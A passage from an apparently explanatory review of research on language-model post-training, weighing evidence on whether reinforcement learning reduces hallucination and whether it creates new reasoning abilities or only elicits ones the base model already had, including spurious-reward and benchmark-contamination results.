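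Gekhman and colleagues used only SFT, so they did not test whether reinforcement learning is required, but one of their experiments counts against that conclusion. They took the training set that was half unknown and replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The model trained on this set answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, while right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. Training for 50 passes no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered. Goldberg had argued that SFT could teach a model to refuse only certain kinds of question, because trainers don't know what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues estimated this by asking the model each question 170 times. Their method takes a lot of compute and is harder to apply to long answers that mix known and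 unknown facts, but it works without reinforcement learning.

Some evidence from longer texts supports the premise. Lin, Gao and colleagues observed in *FLAME* that fine-tuning a model on more factual responses doesn't necessarily make it more factual. According to Gekhman and colleagues' summary of that work, a model trained on responses written with the help of retrieved documents was less factual than one trained on responses the pretrained model had written by itself. The retrieved documents presumably brought in facts the model didn't know.

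### When every fact of one kind is new

Gekhman and colleagues could only infer what PaLM 2-S had learned in pretraining. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Dang, Hu and colleagues controlled what the model knew by inventing people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They made some of these facts known to a base model through extra pretraining and held others back as unknown. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and they repeated the key experiments on three more models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

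They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four kinds of fact. When every example of one kind was unknown, such as every person's major, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on the other kinds and on real questions from Wikidata. This happened after three passes through the data, so stopping early is not always enough. Fine-tuning could change all the weights, so the result again counts against the idea that full fine-tuning would add new facts harmlessly.

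Accuracy depended less on the overall share of unknown facts than on whether the training set still contained any known facts of the same kind. Dang and colleagues replaced between 5% and 100% of the facts of one kind with unknown ones. When they kept the remaining known facts in the training set, accuracy at first declined slowly as the share of unknown facts rose. When they removed the remaining known facts, accuracy dropped sharply even with few unknown facts.

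To see why, they measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words when it produces the next one. As the share of unknown facts rose, the model gave less weight to the person's name when it began its answer. This would make sense if the model had learned to guess, because a model that can't recall any of the people's majors from their names can still lower its training loss by giving plausible majors, whoever the question is about. The harm spread mostly to questions with similar wording, even when their meaning was different.

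Adding a small amount of known material late in training restored much of the attention to names and substantially reduced the errors. The added training was also SFT, so here too the errors could be reduced without reinforcement learning.

### Whether reinforcement learning helps

A reward model is itself a fine-tuned language model, and it may be no better than the model it scores at recognizing a false claim about an obscure person. Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, addressed this with "conservative" reward models, which are built to avoid overrating responses on unfamiliar topics. On biographies and plots of books and films, reinforcement learning with these reward models produced more factual text than either SFT or reinforcement learning with standard reward models. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning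 can reduce hallucination and that the result depends on the reward.

Kang and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers given for unfamiliar examples in its training data. A model trained to answer those examples with confident statements of fact will confidently make things up, while one trained to answer them with "I don't know" will tend to abstain, as happened when Gekhman and colleagues changed the answers.

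Schulman was more cautious than Goldberg about RLHF as it stood. In the lecture he noted that a reward model trained on rankings predicts which of two answers people will prefer, but not how much more accurate the preferred answer is. Labelers often can't check a claim, so training rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right", as The Decoder quotes him. A few months later, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023) described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get.

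Olmo 3's scores for recalling facts don't clearly support either side. They rose after DPO and fell after the reinforcement learning that followed, but both stages arguably count as reinforcement learning under Goldberg's definition. The scores also don't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more hallucination.

The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether truthful models require reinforcement learning, and the successes with relabeled and reintroduced facts make it doubtful. To test the claim fairly, researchers would first measure what a model knows, then train one copy by SFT to answer "I don't know" to questions about things it doesn't know, and another by reinforcement learning with a penalty for wrong answers. They would then compare how often each copy was wrong when both abstained equally often.

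## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, it suggested that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to draw out by prompting. OpenAI reasoned that the training could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. This is the elicitation account of post-training, where elicitation means making a model reliably show an ability its base model already had.

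Even a small amount of post-training can teach a model something new. A hundred questions and answers were enough to teach Llama 3 8B facts from after its pretraining. The amount is also no longer small, if SemiAnalysis is right that post-training and reinforcement learning now use more than half of the compute at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### From "unlocks" to the racing car

The word spread quickly. In November 2022, Scale AI (2022) repeated it in a recap of a talk with Long Ouyang, who had led the InstructGPT paper. The following March, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's base model with the version trained with RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version averaged 74.0%. OpenAI took this to suggest that post-training doesn't substantially change what the base model can do.

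Scores on individual exams changed in both directions. The chemistry olympiad score rose from 51.7% to 63.3%, while the SAT mathematics score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. The chemistry scores are consistent with 31 and 38 correct answers out of 60, so some of the change is probably due to chance. Within a month, *Creating Large Language Model Resistant Exams* (2023) cited the result as a sign that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining.

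The flat average is odd evidence for "unlocking", because RLHF didn't bring anything out on these exams. A multiple-choice question needs only a letter, which a base model can supply without post-training. Free-response questions would have been more revealing, but OpenAI didn't compare the two models on them because its way of sampling long answers probably favors a model that follows instructions. A flat average after RLHF is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

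Lambert's racing-car analogy comes from *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 post in the newsletter Interconnects. Formula 1 teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season improving aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams gain more during the season than from one chassis to the next. Lambert argues that developers likewise extract a great deal from a base model that hardly changes. The second version of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, averaged 48 on evaluations, up from 35, while most of its pretraining stayed the same.

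But Lambert counts midtraining as part of post-training here, including the high-quality text that developers add at the end of pretraining. A model can learn new material from that text, as Olmo 3 probably did when its mathematics average rose by 21 points. Some of the improvement he attributes to post-training may therefore come from new abilities.

Lambert calls the superficial alignment hypothesis "another name" for this theory but then rejects the hypothesis. In both, most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, but they differ on what post-training does. Under the hypothesis, it teaches only format and style, which should take only a few examples. Lambert points out that a base model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learns to write out long reasoning and then scores higher on a range of reasoning tests. This changes how the model works on a problem, and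 the change may take a lot of training.

People who think post-training teaches skills point to datasets such as OpenMathInstruct 2, where scores kept rising up to 14.3 million examples. Lambert replies that most of that gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts now does far better. This is some evidence that post-training brings out existing abilities, though the number of prompts understates the amount of training, since the model makes many attempts at each. Efficient learning also doesn't prove that the ability was already there, as self-taught chess programs show. Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. He advises that it is often safer to assume the model encountered the skill in pretraining. That is a sensible working rule for an engineer, but no experiment could disprove it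 until someone defines "new".

### What would count as a new ability

The most direct criterion counts an ability as new if the base model never succeeds in k samples. With unlimited samples, no ability would meet this criterion, because a language model gives every token some probability, so every possible answer has some chance of appearing. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even random tokens would produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, random sampling would produce a particular 100-token solution about once in 10⁵¹⁸ tries.

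The criterion needs a definite k, the number of samples allowed, because the verdict changes with it. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries on average. It has a 97.5% chance of failing in all of 256 samples, and if it does, then solves the problem after training, the ability will look new. But the same base model has a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 samples and a 95% chance in 30,000.

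One could instead call an ability new if the base model succeeds too rarely to be useful. This is closer to what users care about, but the same ability can then count as new for one user and not for another. If an answer takes 5,000 tokens, one success on this problem takes 50 million tokens on average. That is no use to a student with a homework question, especially one who can't tell which answer is right, but a mathematician looking for a proof that a computer can check might accept it.

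In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) define a model's "accessible support" as the behaviors it can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, optimization and moving away from the starting model. They call training elicitation if it makes these behaviors more likely, and creation if it brings previously unreachable behaviors within reach.

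Their mathematics shows how far mere reweighting can go. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the formula for the best possible result of training with a KL penalty of strength β becomes

odds of a right answer after training = odds before training × exp(1/β)

For the problem above, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. At β = 0.109 the formula makes them even, and at β = 0.05 it makes them about 48,500 to 1. In theory, reinforcement learning can therefore make a success that occurs once in 10,000 tries nearly certain without adding anything the base model didn't already produce.

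Real training can reward a correct answer only after the model has produced one. If the model makes eight attempts at a time, the chance that at least one is correct is 0.08%, so it would need about 1,250 groups of attempts on average before it learned anything from the problem.

A model might learn to solve a hard problem by training on easier ones. Suppose the solution takes four steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 80%, the model will solve the whole problem 41% of the time. It's hard to say whether that is a new ability, because the base model already got each step right fairly often but almost never solved the whole problem.

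The four-step problem fits both of Li and Liu's categories. They distinguish "tail reweighting", which amplifies complete solutions that turn up with enough sampling, from "barrier-crossing discovery", where the model must get through a series of unlikely intermediate steps. Choosing between them takes more than the chance of a right final answer. One also has to know how the training raised the success rate, for instance whether it used search, tools or feedback on single steps.

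Li and Liu present accessible support as a diagnostic concept and say there is no single way to estimate it. It still seems the most useful of these criteria, because applying it requires stating a budget. It also applies to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions can enable it to produce solutions that the base model practically could not, so reinforcement learning isn't the only method that can create abilities.

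### When the base model gets hundreds of tries

Yue and colleagues used the first criterion, with k in the hundreds and sometimes 1,024. They compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions trained by RLVR, on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning about images. With one try per problem, the trained models did better in every comparison. As the number of tries grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. One trained model began nearly 30 points ahead on competition problems but eventually fell behind its base model.

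Training can raise a model's score on one try while lowering its score over many tries. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each 2% of the time. Training raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to 0.1%. The average score for one try rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 tries per problem, though, the base model solves 99% of the test on average and the trained model only 61%. Yue and colleagues saw this kind of shift. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, and more had a rate of zero.

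The crossover shows that trained models lose the ability to solve some problems. By itself, it doesn't show that they gain no new ones, since a model could gain three and lose five. The lists of problems each model solved are more relevant to whether training adds any. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the crossover depended on sampling temperature or training settings. Training makes output less random, so they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped a little, but the base model stayed ahead. Sampling 32 answers per prompt during training instead of 8 also helped slightly. Adding a KL penalty barely changed the score for one try but made the score for 128 tries much lower. Six reinforcement learning algorithms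 gave similar results.

The researchers also tested a 7B model that DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by its much stronger R1 model, a procedure known as distillation. The distilled model scored well above its base model at every k. This result makes pass@k more credible as a measure because it shows that pass@k can detect a gain in coverage when there is one. It also shows that training on a stronger model's text can produce such a gain.

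### Lucky answers and single decisions

A model can get the right answer without reasoning correctly. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Real models guess less evenly, but the chance of a lucky answer still grows with the number of tries, k, and could make a base model look more able than it is.

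To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems with a success rate below 5%, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. For the trained model, the figure was 23 out of 25. On AIME, after setting aside one unclear case, they found sound solutions to five out of six problems for the base model and four out of six for the trained model. Luck therefore doesn't explain the base model's successes, although the AIME counts are tiny. Lucky guesses are less of a concern for code, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

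Yue and colleagues go further and say that the trained model's lines of reasoning already exist in the base model's output. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. For each of two AIME problems, they sampled 16 solutions from the base model and 16 from the trained one. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had perplexity about as low as the most typical of the base model's own.

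Two problems are a very small sample, and averaging over tokens can hide one very unlikely token that a solution depends on. Suppose the base model gives such a token a chance of 1 in 10,000 in a solution of 1,000 tokens. That token adds 9.2 to the total loss but only 0.0092 to the average, which raises the perplexity by less than 1%. The base model would almost never write this solution, even though the solution's perplexity would be ordinary.

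### What longer training adds

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once.

The base model already solved these problems 23.5% of the time on a single try and 60% of the time within four. The result is good evidence that training made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but it does not show whether training helps on problems that the base model solves only once in 10,000 tries.

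Du and colleagues also examined a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthened features connected with layout, such as the start of a new step or the edge of a formula. Under strict grading, which counted only correct answers in the required format, accuracy rose from 5% to 17.5%. It rose much less when the format was ignored, so much of the early gain came from presenting answers in a form the grader could read. Adding the strengthened features directly to the base model's activity, without training, gave 19.2% accuracy under strict grading.

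A further 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy, ignoring format, from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues call a modest genuine reasoning gain. They also found features the model needed for arithmetic, but copying these into the base model recovered only a small part of what training had achieved. They did not sample the base model repeatedly on the problems behind the increase, so here too training may only have made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

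The main result against Yue and colleagues is *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues reported that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the same for curriculum training. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Yue and colleagues wrote about training as people then practiced it and left open whether more of it would eventually let a model solve problems its base model could not.

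### Finishing, reliability and reach

Token limits complicate all these comparisons. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and if it reaches the limit first, it scores zero however good its reasoning was. Training can therefore raise a model's score just by making it answer sooner. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separated this effect from the others in 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, each trained from a model that already wrote out long reasoning.

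Yang splits the gain for a single try into three parts: finishing, reliability and reach. Finishing is the share that comes from answering within the limit, and reliability is the share that comes from being right more often once finished. Reach is the share from problems where the starting model finished eight attempts and got them all wrong. Yang subtracts from reach the starting model's score on problems where the trained model finished eight attempts and got them all wrong, because a model can fail eight times by bad luck on a problem it can solve.

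Leaving reach aside, suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 48%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 82% of those right, for a score of 73.8%. Then

finishing = (0.90 − 0.60) × 0.82 = 24.6 points

reliability = 0.60 × (0.82 − 0.80) = 1.2 points

Anyone who saw only the two scores might think the model had become a far better reasoner.

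At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Yang selected the problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher than the starting models at the 4,000-token limit. The trained models got 68% of these right, while the starting models got 44% at that limit and 80% with 64,000 tokens. Most of the 20 models had been trained under longer limits, at which the starting models already finished nearly everything and the gain was mostly in reliability.

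Reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem and confirmed five. In most of the others, either the starting model solved the problem when given more samples, the trained model's advantage disappeared on a second run, or the two answers differed only in form.

Yang also used language models to compare pairs of solutions and find the step that separated a right one from a wrong one. The pairs came from 40 problems that the starting model solved between one and four times out of eight. In 12 pairs, the only difference was the form of the answer or the grading. The language models identified 26 decisive steps in the remaining pairs, and all 26 also appeared in other samples from the starting model. Often the starting model had written the right step but failed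 to follow it through.

The 2.1 points depend on a strict definition of reach. If the starting model got a problem wrong seven times and ran out of tokens on the eighth, the problem doesn't count. Problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes left unfinished account for about a tenth of the gain in most of the models, and about a third in those with tight token limits. When given 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of the unfinished problems that the trained models got right. All 20 starting models had learned long reasoning before reinforcement learning began, which left less for it to add. Yang had filtered the main physics set to problems that one 8B model could sometimes solve, though a harder, unfiltered set gave much the same result.

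ProRL v2, the successor to ProRL, is the most interesting exception. It trained for 3,000 steps on data that included science problems, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. On physics at that limit, its whole gain came from finishing more attempts, by Yang's main measure. But if problems with unfinished attempts count as unsolved, its reach rises to 6.7 points, while no other model's exceeds 2. It also accounts for two of the five physics successes that held up. Across the models, longer training didn't go with greater reach, so the number of steps probably doesn't fully explain the result.

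Yang also trained an 8B model to test whether rewarding it for solving some problems would help it solve others. Repeated training on 60 hard physics problems raised its success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but didn't change its performance on 293 other hard problems or a separate test set. This is some evidence against the idea that practice on some problems brings others within reach. But the run lasted at most sixty updates, a fiftieth of ProRL v2's training.

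### Borrowing the trained model's decisions

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already has, a small intervention on that model should recover most of the gain. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested several such interventions on Qwen3-4B-Base, using 120 AIME problems. In one, the researchers compared the base model's most likely next token at each position with that of a version trained by reinforcement learning. They let the base model write except where the two tokens differed, at about 4% of positions, and there they inserted the trained model's token.

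| What writes the answer | Right with one try | Right within 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
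| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Those borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain. The trained model nearly always begins with "Alright", and making the base model start with that word recovered 35% of the gain. A single word can't teach a model competition mathematics, so that part of the gain is a very clear case of elicitation.

The other results are harder to interpret. Answers written in this mixed way averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% means the trained model chose about 250 tokens in each. Choosing well at those points may be most of the skill, as with the strong chess engine that differs from a weak one on 5% of its moves. Using the base model's own most likely token at the same points helped only a little. Rules that inserted "Wait", which the trained model writes when it stops to check its work, made the results much worse. The trained model evidently tends to check its work where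 a check is useful, and inserting the word by rule doesn't reproduce that.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training only makes the base model's likely answers more likely. They used a sampling method that favors those answers. It raised accuracy on MATH-500, an easier benchmark, from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On AIME, the sampling method gave no consistent gain. These results count against the simplest version of the elicitation account, though not decisively, because the method also made the model repeat itself and leave more of its long answers without a final result.

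With 256 tries, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the trained model's lead had disappeared, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The mixture solved 67.5%, a statistically clear lead over the trained model, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's decisions can therefore be more useful than its pass@k curve suggests, because the curve also reflects the variety the model lost in training.

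This evidence doesn't rule out that the base model could already make those decisions. Its pretraining data may have included many worked solutions that start with "Alright" and stop to check a sum, but Qwen's developers haven't published that data, so outside researchers can't check.

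## Experiments that control the pretraining data or the reward

If reinforcement learning leads a model to solve problems by a method its base model almost never uses, the model may have learned the method during that training. Alternatively, the method may have appeared often in its pretraining data, and reinforcement learning only made the model use it more. Outsiders can't tell which happened with Qwen and Llama models because their pretraining data is secret. Sampling the base model more often doesn't settle the question, since a method that appears once in 10,000 samples could be weakly remembered from pretraining or could be a chance combination of simpler steps.

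Some researchers have trained small models from scratch on data they generated themselves. Others have used released models but replaced the reward with one that carries no information about the right answer, so any improvement must come from something else.

### Composing known skills

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan et al., 2025) studied whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. For example, if g doubles the last letter of a word and f reverses a word, then f(g(cat)) is "ttac". A model might know both operations but fail to chain them. Yuan and colleagues concluded that models learn composition as a new skill during reinforcement learning.

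In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) point out that this experiment started from a large pretrained model, which may already have seen plenty of composition. The task also asked only for the final output, so nobody could inspect the steps in between. They built an experiment that avoids both problems.

Researchers invented a language of 20 letters in which each letter can expand into certain strings. In one version, a can expand to qs, q to nd, and s to iq. Contraction is the reverse, so ndiq can contract to qiq, then qs, then a. They trained a 12-layer model from scratch on random chains of expansions and contractions, with one rule applied per step. During reinforcement learning, the model then had to contract a long word to the letter it came from. It received a reward of 1 if it kept to the format and ended on the right letter,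 even if some steps in between broke the rules.

The model could write at most 256 tokens. Applying one rule per step, it could solve a level 1 problem within that limit. A level 2 problem would take one step too many, a level 3 problem two too many, and so on up to level 5, so problems above level 1 require shortcuts. A shortcut can merge steps that depend on each other, such as going straight from nds to a, or make separate replacements at once, such as going from ndiq to qs. The pretraining data contained neither kind of shortcut, which nobody could establish for Qwen's pretraining data.

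With 1,024 tries per problem, the pretrained model solved ten of the 16 test problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning on levels 1 to 3, it could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 tries. This result is the opposite of the crossover that Yue and colleagues found in released models.

For thousands of updates, the model mostly got better at ordinary contractions. The shortcuts, or merged steps, began to spread after about 5,000 updates and outnumbered ordinary contractions after about 12,500 updates. Someone who stopped the run early would have concluded that reinforcement learning only strengthens behavior the model already has.

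These problems are hard because of the token limit, since a model with more tokens could solve them one rule at a time. In that respect the gain resembles the one Yang found in released reasoning models, which often scored higher because they finished within the limit. But here the model could finish only by using a kind of step it had never seen, so this gain is a much better candidate for a new ability.

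### Why imitation fell behind

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model by rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers from the model, keeps the successful ones and trains the model to imitate them. This copy improved faster at first but then leveled off, while the model trained with reinforcement learning kept improving. The reinforcement-learning model's lead was largest on the hardest problems.

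The imitating copy tried plenty of shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules. To see why, suppose the model makes G attempts at a problem and n succeed. If a certain rewrite appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, reinforcement learning makes it more or less likely according to the sign of

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

If two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid rewrite appears in one success and both failures, its share among successes minus its share among failures is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so reinforcement learning discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to imitate both successes, including the invalid rewrite. Goldberg had argued in general terms that a learner needs feedback when it is wrong, and this experiment shows one way that matters.

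### What pretraining had to supply

Abdulsalam and colleagues generated the pretraining data themselves, so they could also vary a weight that makes contractions more likely whenever one is possible. If three expansions and one contraction are available, a weight of 1 gives the contraction a chance of 1/4 and a weight of 4 gives it 4/7. Reinforcement learning never reliably produced shortcuts at low weights, but shortcuts appeared earlier and more often as the weight increased. The main experiments used a weight of 4, so they started from data that favored shortcuts.

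A higher weight produces more contractions and longer unbroken runs of them. To separate these two effects, the researchers made a dataset with about as many contractions as the data with a weight of 2, but with fewer in a row. A model pretrained on this dataset did about as badly as one pretrained with a weight of 1. Evidently, the model had to know the individual rules and also have seen them applied one after another before reinforcement learning could compress the sequence.

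In a follow-up, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on logic circuits whose gate names had been replaced with meaningless tokens. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the model to remove one gate at a time, then ran reinforcement learning under a tight token limit. They tested it on four levels of 40 problems each, all too long for the one-gate-at-a-time method. The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at the four levels within 16 tries, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024 tries.

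The model also applied what it had learned to a new case. Training had required it to simplify "X XOR (Y XOR Y)" to X in one step, which works because Y XOR Y is always false. It then correctly simplified "X OR (Y XOR Y)" in seven of nine test circuits, though no stage of this training had demonstrated or required that step. It never simplified "(X AND Y) OR X", which has a different structure and came up 11 times. Qwen3 had presumably read a good deal of Boolean algebra, so the objection to Yuan and colleagues applies here too. The results from the invented language are stronger evidence, though they come from one small model and a very artificial task.

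### Ten steps at 80 percent

A model can also start solving long problems without learning any new kind of step, by becoming more reliable at the steps it already knows. If a solution takes ten steps, and each independently has an 80% chance of being right, the whole solution is right about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 98% per step, it is right about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

It would be odd to call this a new ability, since the model already solved the ten-step problem about one time in nine before the training. If the solution took fifty steps, the same improvement from 80% to 98% on each step would raise the model's success rate from about one in 70,000 to 36%. Judged by whether the base model ever succeeds in a few hundred samples, the training improved an old ability on the ten-step problem and created a new one on the fifty-step problem, even though it did the same thing in both cases.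 The success rate on each step describes the change better than either label.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this mechanism in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with four invented symbol systems. One imitates the rotors of an Enigma machine by adding letters, with A as 0 and Z as 25, so that A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

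Of the chains that a model had failed in all 128 tries before training, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. Multiplying a model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its success on the whole chain fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Since the models never trained on chains, improvement on single steps is a convincing explanation for most of the gain.

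Wang and colleagues argue that a model lacks an ability if it fails "despite exhaustive sampling", and that reinforcement learning therefore created new abilities. But 128 tries are not exhaustive. In their illustration, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time gets all five right 0.24% of the time, and would probably solve the problem at least once in 1,024 tries. Although training improved performance on long chains, it also made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some operations they had already mastered.

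The calculation assumes that errors are independent. A model that corrects its mistakes will succeed more often than the product of the success rates of its steps, while one that always gets one kind of step wrong will fail every chain containing that kind of step, however reliable the other steps become.

### Rewards that say nothing about the answer

Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025) that reinforcement learning could raise a model's mathematics score even when the rewards were random. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before this training, the model scored 49.4%.

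| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards should teach a model nothing, because right and wrong answers receive them equally often. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly did not improve, or got worse, when trained with random or wrong rewards. OLMo 2 improved substantially only with correct rewards.

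Shao and colleagues looked for a habit in Qwen that the training might have strengthened, and found that 65% of its answers contained Python code before the training. The model couldn't run the code, so it wrote the output itself, in one case correctly giving a distance as 10.816653826391969. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28% of the time without. (One of the paper's tables gives 35% for answers without code, but only 28% is consistent with the overall score.) Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 95%.

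This was still a correlation, so the next experiments changed the habit directly. Making the untrained model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Qwen stopped improving when the reward for boxed answers was combined with a ban on Python. But training on wrong answers worked as well on MATH-500 with the ban as without it, so code can't be the whole explanation.

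A random reward can strengthen a habit only if something in the training favors that habit. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability, commonly to 20% of its previous value. Random pushes up and down cancel out on average, but clipping leaves a net effect that pulls a token's probability back once it has moved more than 20% in either direction. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. A 20% rise would take it to 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping can only pull it upward. A token at 0.5 can rise past 0.6 and be pulled back down. As a result, the model gradually becomes more certain of what it already tended to write.

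When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a robust improvement, though some runs still improved by chance. In the first version of the paper, they left the exact mechanism to future work. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they presented clipping as the explanation and warned that large gains on Qwen may not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

### Had Qwen seen the test?

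Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had memorized the MATH-500 benchmark, so they gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released in 2025, after Qwen2.5, Qwen completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

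That is very strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained much of MATH-500, but it doesn't prove that memorized answers caused the gains from random rewards. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems too recent and too random for any model to have seen, and trained Qwen on them. Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards. With random rewards, training was unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. After training with correct rewards, Qwen scored higher than the best of 16 samples it had produced before training on these problems. Llama improved less and didn't exceed its own best of 16.

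But the new problems were also of a different kind from those in MATH-500. They were long calculations with fractions and powers, and the model may have had no better method for these to switch to. Wu and colleagues also gave partial credit for close answers in this experiment, because exact ones were rare. Comparing two years of the same contest is a fairer test. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME. On the 2025 AIME, written after the model's training data cutoff, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This fits the memorization account, though each year has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three points.

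*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the same effect in Qwen's layers. Its hypothesis is that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

### Starting scores that were too low

A model can appear to gain 20 points because someone measured its starting score badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the results in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with Qwen's official scores and other standardized tests. Most of the papers reported much lower scores for the untrained models than these sources did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when tested properly. Chandak and colleagues concede that the comparison is a little unfair because some of the official scores come from prompts with worked examples. Still, a training method that improves reasoning should raise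 scores more than a few examples in the prompt do.

Wu and colleagues found that the usual tests wrapped each question in a chat template, the markers that show a chatbot where a user's message begins and ends. Qwen's base models had not been trained on conversations, and the template greatly lowered their scores. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only brought it back to the score it gets without the template. Shao and colleagues had themselves noticed that the model was oddly sensitive to prompts, and that adding meaningless filler text could raise its starting score.

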